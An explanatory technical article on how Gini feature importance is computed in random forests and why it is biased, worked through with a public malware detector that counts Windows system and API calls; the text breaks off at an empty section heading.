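# Gini feature importance in random forests and the explanation of malware detectors by system calls

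## System calls, random forests and the question of what drives a verdict

Gini importance scores each input of a random forest, a common type of machine-learning classifier, by how much it helped to separate the classes during training. In computer security, the classes are often malware (software written to do harm) and benign programs, and the inputs are often counts of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system while it runs. Researchers train a forest on these counts and draw conclusions about the detector, or about malware, from the highest-scoring calls. The value of these conclusions depends heavily on what was counted and how the forest used the counts.

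Detectors of this kind watch behaviour because the program file is easy to disguise. Malware authors encrypt or scramble their code so that each copy looks different on disk. Nunes, Burnap and colleagues explained in *Getting to the root of the problem* (2019) that running the program gets around much of this disguise, because the malicious code must execute to do harm.

### System calls and API calls

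A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for a service such as reading a file or starting a process. The processor runs ordinary programs in user mode, a restricted state in which they cannot access the disk or the network card directly. The kernel runs in kernel mode, a privileged state, and accesses this hardware for them. On Linux, programs usually make system calls through a library function that copies the arguments into the right registers and then invokes the kernel, according to the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)*.

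An API call is a call to a function in one of the operating system's libraries. The API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions available to programmers. On Windows, an API call can pass through more than one library before it leads to a system call. *Inside the Native API* (Russinovich, 1998) traces what happens when a program opens a file. The program calls CreateFile in the library KERNEL32, which calls NtCreateFile in a lower library, NTDLL. NtCreateFile is a stub of a few instructions that loads a number identifying the service and switches the processor to kernel mode. The kernel then looks up the number in a table and runs the matching routine. The instruction that switches modes has changed since 1998, but the layers remain, and Microsoft's *Using Nt and Zw Versions of the Native System Services Routines* describes the same arrangement.

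Call counts at the two layers do not match. CreateFileA and CreateFileW, two variants of one API function, both end in NtCreateFile. GetCurrentProcess makes no system call, because the library already has the value to return. A program can also skip KERNEL32 and call NTDLL directly. A call count therefore means little unless one knows at which layer the calls were counted.

### Recording a run

Analysts record what malware does by executing it in a sandbox, an isolated machine they can discard afterwards. CAPE, an open-source sandbox derived from the older Cuckoo, starts a fresh virtual machine for each analysis, executes the file there and logs its behavior. One execution of one program is called a run.

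Calls are logged by hooks, which are pieces of code inserted into the path of a call to record it and then let it proceed. User-level recording places the hooks inside the watched program's process. In Cuckoo Monitor, the Cuckoo component that does this, a jump diverts each hooked call to the logging code. Cuckoo Monitor can also skip long sleeps, which would otherwise use up the analysis time, and it keeps checking that the malware has not removed the hooks. A recorded run therefore differs slightly from what the program would have done unmonitored.

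Kernel-level recording places the hooks inside the operating system. Nunes and colleagues wrote a driver that intercepts all but one of the entries in the kernel's table of system calls (hooking the remaining one crashed the system). Such a driver logs every process on the machine, including legitimate processes into which malware has injected its code. A user-level recorder that follows only the original process may miss that activity. It is also harder for malware to hide from a recorder that has more privileges than it does. However, the kernel log does not contain API calls that never reach the kernel, or the route by which a request arrived. In Nunes and colleagues' survey of the literature, 72% of the tools recorded at user level. The recording level also affects importance rankings, since forests trained on the two kinds of log ranked different calls highest.

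### From a trace to a row of counts

In *Run-time Classification of Malicious Processes Using System Call Analysis*, Canzanese, Mancoridis and Kam define a trace, the log of a run, as the list of system calls in the order they occur. A forest needs a table with a fixed number of columns, and the simplest way to get one is to count the calls. Each run has a row and each call has a column. For the trace NtCreateFile, NtReadFile, NtReadFile, NtWriteFile, NtClose, the row has a 2 under NtReadFile, a 1 under each of the other three names, and a 0 under every call the run didn't make.

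The row omits the order, arguments and timing of the calls. A program that reads a file and then overwrites it, as ransomware does, can produce the same row as one that writes a file and reads it back. *Malware Detection based on API calls* (Fellicious, Bischof and colleagues, 2025) shows one logged call to NtQuerySystemInformation in full, with its time, process identifiers and four parameters, including the code 192 for the kind of information requested. In the row, this call adds 1 to one column, as would a request for quite different information. A burst of file writes in one second looks the same as an equal number spread over minutes.

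One reason to ignore the order of system calls is that malware authors can shuffle calls that do not depend on one another, which leaves the counts unchanged. How often a call occurs may also matter less than expected. For Android programs, *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) reports only a minor difference in performance between forests trained on how often each call occurred and forests trained on whether it occurred at all.

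### Trees and forests

A decision tree is a branching series of threshold tests. The first test might be whether a run called NtDelayExecution, the system call behind the Windows function Sleep, more than 12 times. Rows above the threshold go down one branch and the rest go down the other. Further tests split each group until the rows reach the end points, or leaves, which assign the classes. The training algorithm chooses each test by searching through columns and thresholds for the split that leaves the two groups least mixed, by a measure such as Gini impurity, which is zero when a group contains a single class. It then repeats the search within each group.

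A tree grown until its leaves are pure fits its training rows almost perfectly, including patterns that arose by chance, and does worse on new rows. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, proposed growing many trees that differ at random and combining their predictions. Part of the difference comes from growing each tree on a bootstrap sample, which has as many rows as the training set, picked at random with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others never. With N rows, the chance that a given row never appears is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. The rows used to grow a tree are its in-bag rows, and the rest are its out-of-bag rows.

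The rest of the difference between the trees arises because, at each split, the algorithm draws a small random group of columns and looks for the best test among those only. Without this restriction, one strong column would supply the first split in nearly every tree, and the trees would tend to make the same mistakes. Breiman proved that a forest's error on new data is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s measures how reliably the trees favour the right class and ρ is the average correlation between them. He thought the bound was probably loose, but it shows why using randomness to lower ρ helps, as long as s does not fall too far. In his test on recognising printed letters, single trees had an error rate of 19.8% and the forest 3.5%. The random draw also affects feature rankings, because a column that would always lose to a stronger one still gets splits when the stronger one is not drawn.

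Breiman grew the trees to full size and gave each tree one vote. The defaults in scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier*, a standard implementation, are similar. It grows 100 full-size trees and considers a random group of columns at each split, with the group's size set to the square root of the total number of columns. It averages the class shares in the leaves that a row reaches instead of counting votes, but the two methods give the same result when the leaves are pure.

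Out-of-bag rows make it possible to test a forest without setting aside any data. For each row, one combines the predictions of the trees that were not trained on it, about 37 in a forest of 100, and compares the result with the true class. This differs from a test on held-out data, which no tree in the forest was trained on, because a row that is out-of-bag for one tree is in-bag for most of the others.

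### A detector built on 59 functions

The detector of Fellicious and colleagues is a good running example because the data and code are public. Working with the security firm G DATA, they gathered about 330,000 malware files between May and November 2023, along with 10,000 benign ones, and ran each for 360 seconds in a Windows 10 virtual machine with a simulated internet connection. They logged calls to 59 NTDLL functions, which they had selected with the firm's experts. Strictly speaking, these are API calls, but NTDLL consists largely of stubs that lead straight into the kernel, so the counts should be close to counts of system calls.

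Most benign software has a graphical interface and most malware does not, so including graphical programs would have made the task too easy. The team therefore used only benign programs that have no graphical interface and need no user input, including Windows service programs. That was sensible, but it means the forest learned to tell malware from background software rather than from benign software in general.

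Merilehto repeated the work on the same data in *Malware Detection based on API Calls* (January 2026). He dropped files with ambiguous labels, which left 334,044 samples, about 97% of them malware. He trained scikit-learn's default random forest on 250,533 rows and held out 83,511. Each tree was therefore trained on about 158,000 distinct rows, with about 92,000 out-of-bag, and considered seven of the 59 columns at each split.

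Accuracy is nearly useless on a table this lopsided, because a detector that labels every program malware is right in more than 96% of cases. Both studies therefore treat benign as the positive class and report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R). Precision is the share of programs labelled benign that are benign, and recall is the share of benign programs that the forest labels benign. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R) and stays low if either rate is low. The original forest had a precision of 0.9104 and a recall of 0.8205, which gives an F1 of 0.8631. Merilehto got 0.8717, averaged over three repetitions with different random seeds.

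His rates imply that, of about 2,600 benign programs among the held-out rows, the forest recognised some 2,160 and flagged about 430 as malware. It missed roughly 200 of some 81,000 malicious programs. The same forest would have an F1 above 0.99 if malware were the positive class, so any F1 score has to be reported together with the choice of positive class.

Both studies also varied how many calls they counted from each trace. In the reproduction, F1 was 0.21 when the count stopped after the first 50 calls, 0.76 after 100 and 0.80 after 250. It peaked at 2,500 calls and then stayed about level, with 0.8689 at 100,000. In any run that reaches the 2,500-call limit, the 59 counts add up to exactly 2,500, so a higher count for one call means a lower total for the others.

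To see whether order would help after all, both studies also counted pairs and triples of consecutive calls. These are the scores at 2,500 calls:

| What the columns count | Columns | F1, original | F1, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single calls | 59 | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |
| Pairs | 2,540 | 0.8546 | 0.8660 |
| Triples | 5,483 | 0.6887 | 0.7064 |
| All of these together | 8,082 | 0.8325 | 0.8529 |

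Counting short sequences of system calls did not improve detection here, and counting triples made it worse, probably because triples spread the counts thinly over thousands of columns. The agreement between the studies is good evidence that the calculation is sound, but Merilehto used the same recorded runs, so their agreement doesn't show whether the results hold for other malware or machines.

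### Three meanings of "which calls drive the verdict"

Merilehto left the question of which functions contribute most to the classification for future work. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) distinguish explaining a model from explaining the phenomenon it was trained on, and explaining all cases from explaining one. For malware, these distinctions divide Merilehto's question into three, which should be kept separate before anyone computes a ranking for this forest.

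One question is which columns the forest relies on across all runs. The people who build and maintain the detector want to know this. If the top column reflects a quirk of the sandbox, they have found a bug; if forty of the 59 columns hardly matter, they can stop logging them; and if the verdict depends on two or three calls, an attacker may need to alter only those. Gini importance is computed from the splits the forest made in training, so this is the question it might answer.

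Another question is what decided the verdict on one particular run. An analyst with an alert has to judge whether the file is one of those 430 false alarms, and where in the trace to look first. An overall ranking may not help her, because a column that splits few rows in the forest as a whole may have decided the verdict on this run, and the top-ranked column may have had an unremarkable value.

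Malware researchers usually want to know which system calls distinguish malware in the world, so that they can describe how it behaves or write detection rules that work elsewhere. These calls can differ from the ones a forest uses, even if the forest is very accurate. Catav and colleagues give the example of genes whose activity rises and falls together. A scientist considers them equally important because they carry the same information about a disease, while an engineer cares only about the ones the model uses. The same problem arises with two system calls that nearly always occur together. The choice of benign programs can also place a call at the top of the ranking that would drop out if the malware were compared with ordinary desktop software.

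*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) reports that leading detectors trained on sandbox traces degrade severely on real users' computers, and that training on data from such computers only partly closes the gap. At least some of what those detectors had learned was therefore specific to the sandbox. More generally, *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) cautions that importance scores give insight into the process behind the data only under certain conditions.

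Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, clarify these distinctions by asking what it would mean for a feature to have no importance. For a call count, it could mean that changing the count never changes the forest's output. It could mean that the count is statistically independent of the class, or that it is independent once all the other counts are known. It could also mean that the best achievable error would be no higher without that column, or that forcing the count to a different value would leave the outcome as it was. A feature can easily meet some of these conditions and not others. If two columns are exact copies, neither adds anything once the other is known, yet both may be strongly related to the class and the forest may split on both. The last condition is causal, and whether it holds can depend on whether the outcome is the forest's verdict or the program's harmfulness.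 Adding a thousand pointless file reads to a piece of malware changes its row, and perhaps the forest's verdict, but the program is as harmful as before.

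## How Gini importance is computed

When growing a tree, the training algorithm chooses the candidate split that best separates the classes. To compute Gini importance, the software adds the fall in impurity from each split to a total for the column used in that split. A column's score is the average of its totals over all the trees. The trained forest already contains the numbers needed, so the software can report the score without new data or further predictions.

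### Impurity and its fall at a split

For a group t of rows, Gini impurity is

G(t) = 1 − Σ s(c)²

where s(c) is the share of the group that belongs to class c, and the sum runs over the classes. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, uses the equivalent form Σ s(c)(1 − s(c)). Either way, it is the chance that two rows picked at random from the group, with replacement, belong to different classes. With two classes and a malware share of q, it equals 2q(1 − q), which is 0 for a pure group and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the classes are equally common. In Merilehto's training data, where about 97% of the programs are malware, the impurity is only about 0.06 before any split.

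Suppose a split sends N(a) of the group's N(t) rows to one side, a, and the other N(b) rows to the other side, b. The fall in impurity is

δ(t) = G(t) − (N(a)/N(t))·G(a) − (N(b)/N(t))·G(b)

For two classes this simplifies to

δ(t) = 2uv(q(a) − q(b))²

where u and v are the shares of the rows on the two sides, and q(a) and q(b) are the malware shares there. A split therefore counts for most when it divides the rows evenly and the two sides differ strongly.

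Because of the square, the fall is never negative, and it is zero only if both sides have the same mix of classes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that a column's total can therefore only grow or stay level as a tree gets deeper. The square also removes the direction of the difference, so a high score for NtDelayExecution doesn't show whether malware sleeps more or less than benign programs.

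### From splits to a score

The fall δ(t) can be large even when a split affects very few rows. Near the bottom of a tree, a split that separates one malicious run from one benign run has a δ of 0.5, about eight times the impurity of Merilehto's whole training set, but it affects only two of 250,533 rows. Gini importance therefore multiplies each fall by N(t)/N, the share of the tree's N rows that reach the split, which reduces this split's contribution to 0.000004.

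The score of column j in a tree T is

Imp(j, T) = Σ (N(t)/N)·δ(t), summed over the splits t in T that test column j

and its score in the forest is the average of Imp(j, T) over the trees. As an algorithm, with the scaling that scikit-learn uses:

1. For one tree, set every column's total to zero.
2. At each split, compute N(t)·G(t) − N(a)·G(a) − N(b)·G(b) and add it to the total of the column that the split tests.
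3. Divide all the totals by N.
4. Divide them by their sum, so that they add up to one.
5. Do the same for every other tree, and average each column's results.

The code for steps 1 to 4 is a few dozen lines in the Linux distribution Debian's copy of the scikit-learn source file *_tree.pyx*. It reads the impurities and row counts stored in the tree during training. These are calculated from the tree's in-bag rows, and a row that the bootstrap picked twice counts twice.

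The sum for a single tree is older than random forests. Li and colleagues trace it to *Classification and Regression Trees*, the 1984 book by Breiman and three co-authors that introduced CART, the standard method of growing trees by binary splits. According to *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees* (Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2013), Breiman proposed averaging it over a forest in work from 2001 and 2002. He also proposed permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a column's values reduces a forest's accuracy, so "Breiman's importance" can mean either score. *Beware Default Random Forest Importances* (Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues, 2018) quotes Breiman and his collaborator Adele Cutler as calling the Gini version fast and "often very consistent" with the permutation version.

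### A tree grown on ten runs

This example uses a table of five malware runs (M1 to M5) and five runs of benign programs (B1 to B5), with three columns. W is 1 if the run called WriteProcessMemory and 0 otherwise. This Windows function writes into another process's memory, and malware can use it to inject code. D is the number of calls to NtDelayExecution, and R is the number of calls to NtReadFile.

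| Run | W | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| M2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| M3 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| M4 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| M5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| B4 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| B5 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the tree uses each run exactly once and considers all three columns at every split.

The root, which contains all ten runs, has an impurity of 0.50. Splitting it on W puts M1 to M4 and B1 on one side, and M5 and B2 to B5 on the other. Each side has four runs of one class and one of the other, so its impurity is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The split therefore reduces impurity by 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18.

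D and R do much worse at the root. When the runs are sorted by either column, benign and malicious runs alternate throughout. The best threshold on either column cuts off a single run at one end, which lowers the impurity by 0.056. Splitting any one run from a group of five benign and five malicious runs lowers it by that amount, so no column with ten distinct values could do worse.

The W = 1 side contains four malicious runs and B1. B1 called NtDelayExecution once and the others called it at least twice, so a threshold of 1.5 on D separates them. Impurity on this side falls from 0.32 to 0, and half the runs reach the split, so D gets 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. On the W = 0 side, M5 is the only malicious run. Its value of D lies between those of the other runs, so a single threshold on D can't isolate it. It has the lowest value of R, however, so a threshold of 1.5 on R does, and R also gets 0.16.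 All four leaves are now pure, and the tree is complete.

The totals are 0.18 for W, 0.16 for D and 0.16 for R. Scaled to add up to one, they become 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32.

D and R together have 64% of the importance, but both could well be noise columns. In a group of five runs, a column of random values would put the odd one out at one end two times in five, and the algorithm had two such columns to choose from on each side. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that sleeping and reading files are nearly as informative as writing into another process's memory.

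### Why the falls add up to the root impurity

The three unscaled totals add up to 0.50, exactly the impurity of the root. This happens in every fully grown tree. When a split creates a group, the group's weighted impurity enters the sum with a minus sign. When a later split divides that group, the same quantity enters again with a plus sign, and the two cancel. Only the root, which no split created, and the leaves, which no split divides, are left over:

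Σ Imp(j, T) = G(root) − Σ (N(l)/N)·G(l)

The left sum runs over the columns and the right sum over the leaves l. In *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, Scornet (2020) proves this for trees that predict a number, using the variance of the outcome in place of Gini impurity. He notes that the argument works for any impurity measure. If the leaves are pure, the last term is zero and the total equals the root impurity, whatever the columns contain.

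So all the impurity in the training data ends up in some column's total, including any that the tree removed by fitting chance patterns. In the extreme case described by Li and colleagues, every column is noise and the tree grows until its leaves are pure, so the noise columns share the entire variance of the outcome. Merilehto's trees were fully grown, the default in scikit-learn, so the unscaled total across columns should be close to 0.06 in each tree. If he had shuffled the labels before training, that total would have been about the same (provided that few runs have identical counts), although the detector would have been useless.

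In regression, the total divided by the variance of the outcome is the tree's R², the proportion of variance it explains in its own training rows. A fully grown tree has an R² of one on those rows because it has in effect memorised them. Scornet stresses that this is not evidence that the tree will be accurate on new data.

The order of the splits affects how the total is divided. In a forest, the random draw at the root might offer only D and R. They tie at 0.056, and suppose the algorithm takes D with a threshold of 1.5, which cuts off B1. If the next draw includes W, splitting on it now yields a pure group, M1 to M4, and a group of five in which M5 is the only malware. The weighted fall is 0.284, much more than W had at the root of the other tree. R then isolates M5 for 0.16, as before. The ten runs end up in the same four leaves as in the other tree, but the scaled scores are different:

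| Column | Root split on W | Root split on D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| R | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

In both trees the split on D removes only B1, but it scores 0.32 after the split on W and 0.11 before it. Scornet proves that such differences can persist even with unlimited data. When the outcome is a product of the columns, two equally good trees can give the same column different scores, and in his example the column that the tree splits on later gets the higher score. When columns interact, a column's position near the top of a tree is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The scores of a single tree are unreliable for this reason, but averaging over many trees evens out the effects of split order.

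### Scaling in scikit-learn and randomForest

Gini importance is the default score in scikit-learn and in randomForest, the standard R package for random forests. Parr and colleagues attribute randomForest's default to speed, since permutation importance takes longer to compute. In randomForest's output, Gini importance appears in the column MeanDecreaseGini and is also called "type 2" importance.

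The two packages report it on different scales. Scikit-learn scales each tree's scores to a total of one before averaging. randomForest averages the falls over the trees but doesn't divide them by the number of rows or by their sum. Its scores therefore add up to roughly the number of rows times the root impurity. For the ten-run tree that starts with W:

| Column | Weighted fall | scikit-learn | randomForest |
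|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| D | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| R | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

On Merilehto's training set, the scores would add up to 1 in scikit-learn and to about 15,000 in randomForest.

In a forest of fully grown trees, the choice of scale hardly affects the ranking, because all the trees have nearly the same unscaled total. It can matter if the trees are shallow. If each tree has only one split, a tree that splits on W for a fall of 0.18 gives W a scaled score of 1, and a tree that splits on D for a fall of 0.056 gives D the same score. Scaling therefore gives the two trees equal weight, while the unscaled falls would preserve the difference between them.

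Gini scores from randomForest and scikit-learn can't be compared directly between studies. randomForest's scores grow in proportion to the number of rows and also depend on the mix of classes. Scikit-learn's scores are shares of a fixed total, so they depend on the number of columns. With 59 columns the average score is 0.017, so a score of 0.05 is about three times the average. With the 8,082 columns of Merilehto's largest table, it would be about 400 times the average. Removing a column and retraining also raises the scores of at least some of the others, even if their relation to malware is unchanged.

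### What the score estimates with unlimited data

As defined so far, the score only describes the trees. To use it as evidence about malware, we would like to know what it converges to as the number of runs grows. Scornet wrote of Gini importance that "we do not even know what this indicator estimates", although people had used it to rank features for almost two decades. There are answers for some special cases.

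Louppe and colleagues worked out the case of totally randomised trees on categorical columns. Such a tree picks the column for each split at random from those it has not yet used on that branch, without looking at the classes. It then makes one branch for every value of the column, and it stops only when it has used all the columns. With m columns, and with unlimited data and trees, the importance of a column X for the class Y is

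Imp(X) = Σ 1/(C(m, k)·(m − k)) · Σ I(X; Y | B)

The outer sum runs over k from 0 to m − 1, the inner sum runs over every set B of k other columns, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k columns out of m. I(X; Y | B) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much X reduces the uncertainty about the class once the columns in B are known. Louppe and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, but they show that the formula also holds for Gini impurity if the average fall in Gini impurity replaces the conditional mutual information.

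With these weights, the importance of X is the average information it adds about the class when the columns are revealed one at a time, given the columns before it. The average is over all possible orders of the columns. Each branch of a totally randomised tree tests the columns in one such order, chosen at random.

It follows that the scores add up to the total information that the columns together carry about the class. It also follows that a column scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning that it adds no information whichever other columns are already known. Adding irrelevant columns also leaves the scores of the relevant ones unchanged.

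Ordinary forests lack these guarantees, because they choose the best column from a random group at each split. Louppe and colleagues give the example of a column that matches the class perfectly and another that is a slightly noisy copy of it. Totally randomised trees give the two nearly equal scores. If the algorithm instead compares both columns at every split, it always chooses the perfect one at the root. That split separates the classes completely, so the copy is never used and scores zero, as an irrelevant column would. Louppe and colleagues call this masking. If there is also a third column of pure noise and the algorithm still compares two at a time, it sometimes has to choose between the noisy copy and the noise at the root. It then picks the copy, which therefore gets a positive score. For a malware detector, this means that the score of one system call can depend on how many irrelevant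 calls the sandbox logs.

They also measured the effect on a small problem, recognising the digits 0 to 9 from the seven lights of a digital display. The lights' scores always added up to 3.321 bits, the information needed to identify one of ten digits. When each split in the trees used a light picked totally at random, the lower left light scored 0.656 and the lower right one 0.225. When each split used the best of all seven lights, they scored 0.835 and 0.120, and the middle light fell from third place to fourth.

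Scornet analysed the trees that forests actually use, with binary splits that lower impurity as far as possible, but in a simpler world. His outcome is a number of the form

Y = m₁(X₁) + … + m_d(X_d) + ε

where each column makes its own separate contribution, ε is random noise with variance σ², and the columns are independent of one another. In this model there is only one sensible way to divide the explained variance, which is to give each column the variance of its own contribution, Var(m_j(X_j)). Scornet proves that the unscaled score converges to exactly this. If Y rises linearly with a column whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the slope is α, the score converges to α²/12, so a column with twice the slope gets four times the score.

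The proof requires that the trees stop growing while their leaves still contain many rows. In fully grown trees, the columns' scores also include the noise, and their total converges to the explained variance plus σ². Scornet concludes that one should never use Gini importance from fully grown trees. *Just Add Noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) shows that this noise can raise one column's score above another's. In its example, a continuous column and a yes-or-no column contribute equally to the outcome, and the noise has the same variance as each contribution. As the amount of data grows, the scaled scores of fully grown trees converge to 2/3 for the continuous column and 1/3 for the yes-or-no column, rather than to equal scores, because a branch can split on the yes-or-no column only once and later splits have to use the continuous one.

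It is unclear how much of this applies to malware detection. The variance of a label coded as 0 or 1 is q(1 − q), half its Gini impurity, so the identity for the total applies directly to classifiers. Scornet's theorem about separate contributions does not, and he says that extending it to classification is not straightforward. Its conditions would also be hard to meet. Call counts are not independent, if only because Merilehto's limit of 2,500 calls per run makes them depend on one another. The calls are also unlikely to contribute separately. Debuggers, like malware, write into other processes' memory, so how suspicious WriteProcessMemory is depends on what else the program did.

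Gilles Louppe, who led the 2013 paper, defended the score in a post to scikit-learn's mailing list, *Breiman vs. scikit-learn definition of Feature Importance* (Louppe, 2018). He wrote that it is provably unbiased if the trees choose their splits totally at random and the user limits their depth to avoid splitting on noise. Merilehto used scikit-learn's default random forest, which doesn't choose splits totally at random or limit depth.

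## Why calls with many distinct counts and many splits score too high

In a default random forest, two system calls that are equally informative about malware can get very different Gini scores. A call whose counts vary widely between runs tends to score higher than one that programs make once or not at all, and a common call tends to score higher than a rare one. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) describes both biases in the context of genetic data. They arise because a call with more distinct counts offers more thresholds to split on, because the forest scores each split on the same rows it used to choose that split, and because a rare call can affect only a few runs.

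### Thresholds and lucky splits

A column's cardinality is the number of distinct values it takes. A column with k distinct values in a group of runs offers k − 1 thresholds for splitting that group. In a group of five runs, a count that differs in every run offers four thresholds, while a yes-or-no column, or flag, offers one. The training algorithm tries every threshold and keeps the best, so a column with more thresholds is more likely to produce a good split by chance.

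If the columns are pure noise and a group has four malware runs and one benign run, a count with five distinct values has a 2/5 probability of putting the benign run at one end and so isolating it, as in the ten-run example. A fair flag, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance in each run, isolates it only if the benign run has one value and all four malware runs have the other, which has probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16.

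The forest compares several columns at each split, which increases the chance that at least one isolates the benign run by luck. With ten noise counts, the probability of this is 1 − (3/5)¹⁰ = 0.994. With ten fair flags, it is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰ = 0.476. Merilehto's forest considers seven columns at a time, so the probabilities would be 0.972 for noise counts and 0.364 for fair flags. For a single column, the relative gap is wider in larger groups. Among nine malware runs and one benign run, a noise count isolates the benign run one time in five, and a fair flag one time in 512.

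This is a form of multiple testing, in which running enough statistical tests will turn up an association by chance. With two classes, N(t)·δ(t)/G(t) equals the chi-squared statistic for the association between the split and the class. So choosing the best of a hundred thresholds amounts to running a hundred chi-squared tests, many of them on nearly the same division of the rows, and keeping the largest statistic.

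Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the effect in simulations with 120 rows and five columns. One column was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. A split can send any subset of unordered categories to one side, so four categories allow seven different splits and twenty allow up to 524,287. In one set of simulations, all the columns and the two-class label were independent of one another, so an unbiased score would have had the same average for every column. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the R package randomForest gave much higher average Gini scores to the continuous column and to the columns with many categories. Strobl and colleagues also counted how often the trees split on each column, and the Gini scores were even more biased than these counts.

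In another set, the two-category column was informative. The label was 1 in 30% of the rows in one category and 70% in the other. The column's average Gini score was only slightly higher than when it had been noise, and the ranking did not identify it as informative. The splits on noise also made the forest less accurate. It misclassified 40.3% of new rows, while a rule using the informative column alone would have misclassified 30%. A forest that chooses columns using a test that accounts for the number of categories misclassified 34.9%.

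Bootstrap sampling adds to the problem. Strobl and colleagues ran chi-squared tests between the label and the categorical noise columns. On the original rows, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no association. On bootstrap samples of the same rows, the p-values shifted towards 0, and the shift was larger for columns with more categories. Any sample contains some association by chance, and the bootstrap exaggerates it by repeating some rows and omitting others.

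By a rough calculation, resampling doubles the average chi-squared statistic, because it adds a deviation with about the same variance as the chance deviation in the original rows. The statistic rises from about 1 to 2 for a flag, and from about 19 to 38 for a column with twenty categories. Collecting more rows doesn't help, since the bootstrap sample grows with the data, but drawing 63.2% of the rows without replacement removes the effect. This change in sampling makes little difference to the ranking in ordinary random forests, because the bias from the number of possible splits is much larger. Strobl and colleagues saw a clear benefit only in forests already free of that bias.

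Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, later repeated the simulation with the same five kinds of column but more data (1,000 rows at a time) and smaller trees (limited to five levels). All five noise columns still got positive scores, and among the categorical ones, those with more categories scored higher. They then made the two-category column informative to see how strong it had to be to rank first. When the outcome was a class, the column had to match the label in more than about 60% of the rows. More data and shallower trees helped, but a weakly informative two-category column could still rank below pure noise.

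### Continuous columns and flags with unlimited data

For continuous columns, Li and Melikechi proved that the bias doesn't disappear even in a table as large as Merilehto's. Their first theorem concerns a table in which the label is independent of each column, some columns are continuous (no two rows share a value), and the rest have a fixed number of categories. As the number of rows grows, the probability that the root splits on a continuous column tends to one. This holds even with one continuous column and a hundred flags, and however the columns depend on one another.

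The proof multiplies each fall in impurity by the number of rows, n, before comparing them. A flag has only one possible split, and its multiplied fall stays about as large as one chi-squared statistic, however many rows there are. A continuous column has n − 1 possible splits, and the largest of their multiplied falls grows without limit as n increases, but very slowly. It grows roughly in proportion to log(log n), which is 1.5 for 100 rows and 2.5 for Merilehto's 250,533. In real tables, therefore, a noise flag will still sometimes beat a noise count at the root.

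Li and Melikechi also worked out that the best split on a continuous noise column cuts off a vanishing share of the rows at one end, because the class mix of a few rows varies much more by chance than that of a large group. Similarly, in the ten-run table, the best threshold on D at the root cut off a single run. Such a split leaves nearly all the rows in one group, where the noise columns can be chosen again.

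A second theorem extends the result from the root to whole trees. It requires that the label is independent of all the columns jointly, that the trees have limited depth, and that every group the tree splits contains at least a fixed fraction of all the rows. The categorical columns' share of the total importance then tends to zero. Scikit-learn's scaled scores for such a table would therefore assign nearly all the importance to the continuous columns, even though no column helps predict the label. Continuous columns that are interchangeable and unrelated to the label have equal expected scaled scores.

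The earlier example in which two equally strong columns score 2/3 and 1/3 follows from a theorem about informative columns. The outcome is

Y = f(X) + g(Z) + ε

where X is continuous, Z is a flag, and ε is noise with variance σ². In fully grown trees, the unscaled scores converge to

Imp(Z) → Var(g(Z))

Imp(X) → Var(f(X)) + σ²

The tree splits on Z only at the root, so all the impurity reduction from fitting the noise is added to X's score. If the noise had eight times the variance of X's contribution and of Z's, the scaled scores would be 9/10 for X and 1/10 for Z, although the two would still be equally informative.

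The theorem assumes that X, Z and ε are independent, and that Z contributes more variance than any single split on X can remove, so the tree splits on Z first. The example meets this second condition because X is normally distributed and the best single split removes 2/π, or about 64%, of its variance. A label of 0 or 1 doesn't fit the model, because its random variation depends on X and Z, but a tree that classifies malware can still split on a flag only once in each branch. None of the three theorems covers bootstrap sampling or the random draw of columns at each split.

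Li and Melikechi tested ordinary random forests on simulated data. Each data set had 200 rows, 25 continuous columns and 25 binary columns, and five columns of each kind were informative. The forest regularly ranked all 25 continuous columns above all the binary ones, so 20 uninformative continuous columns outranked the five informative binary columns. They had noticed the problem in medical data, including a data set of 306 bladder cancer patients that recorded 423 continuous measurements of small RNA molecules, age, and tumour stage at one of three levels. Stage is an established predictor of survival, but its median rank over 50 random seeds was 36th.

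Call counts fall between the two kinds of column in these theorems. Because Merilehto limits each run to 2,500 calls, a count can take at most 2,501 values, so with enough runs, many runs must share a value. Strictly, such a count is a column with very many categories under the theorems, and the probability that it beats a flag need not tend to one. But it has up to 2,500 possible thresholds, while a flag has one, and a tree can split on it many times in the same branch.

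### Credit for fitting the training rows

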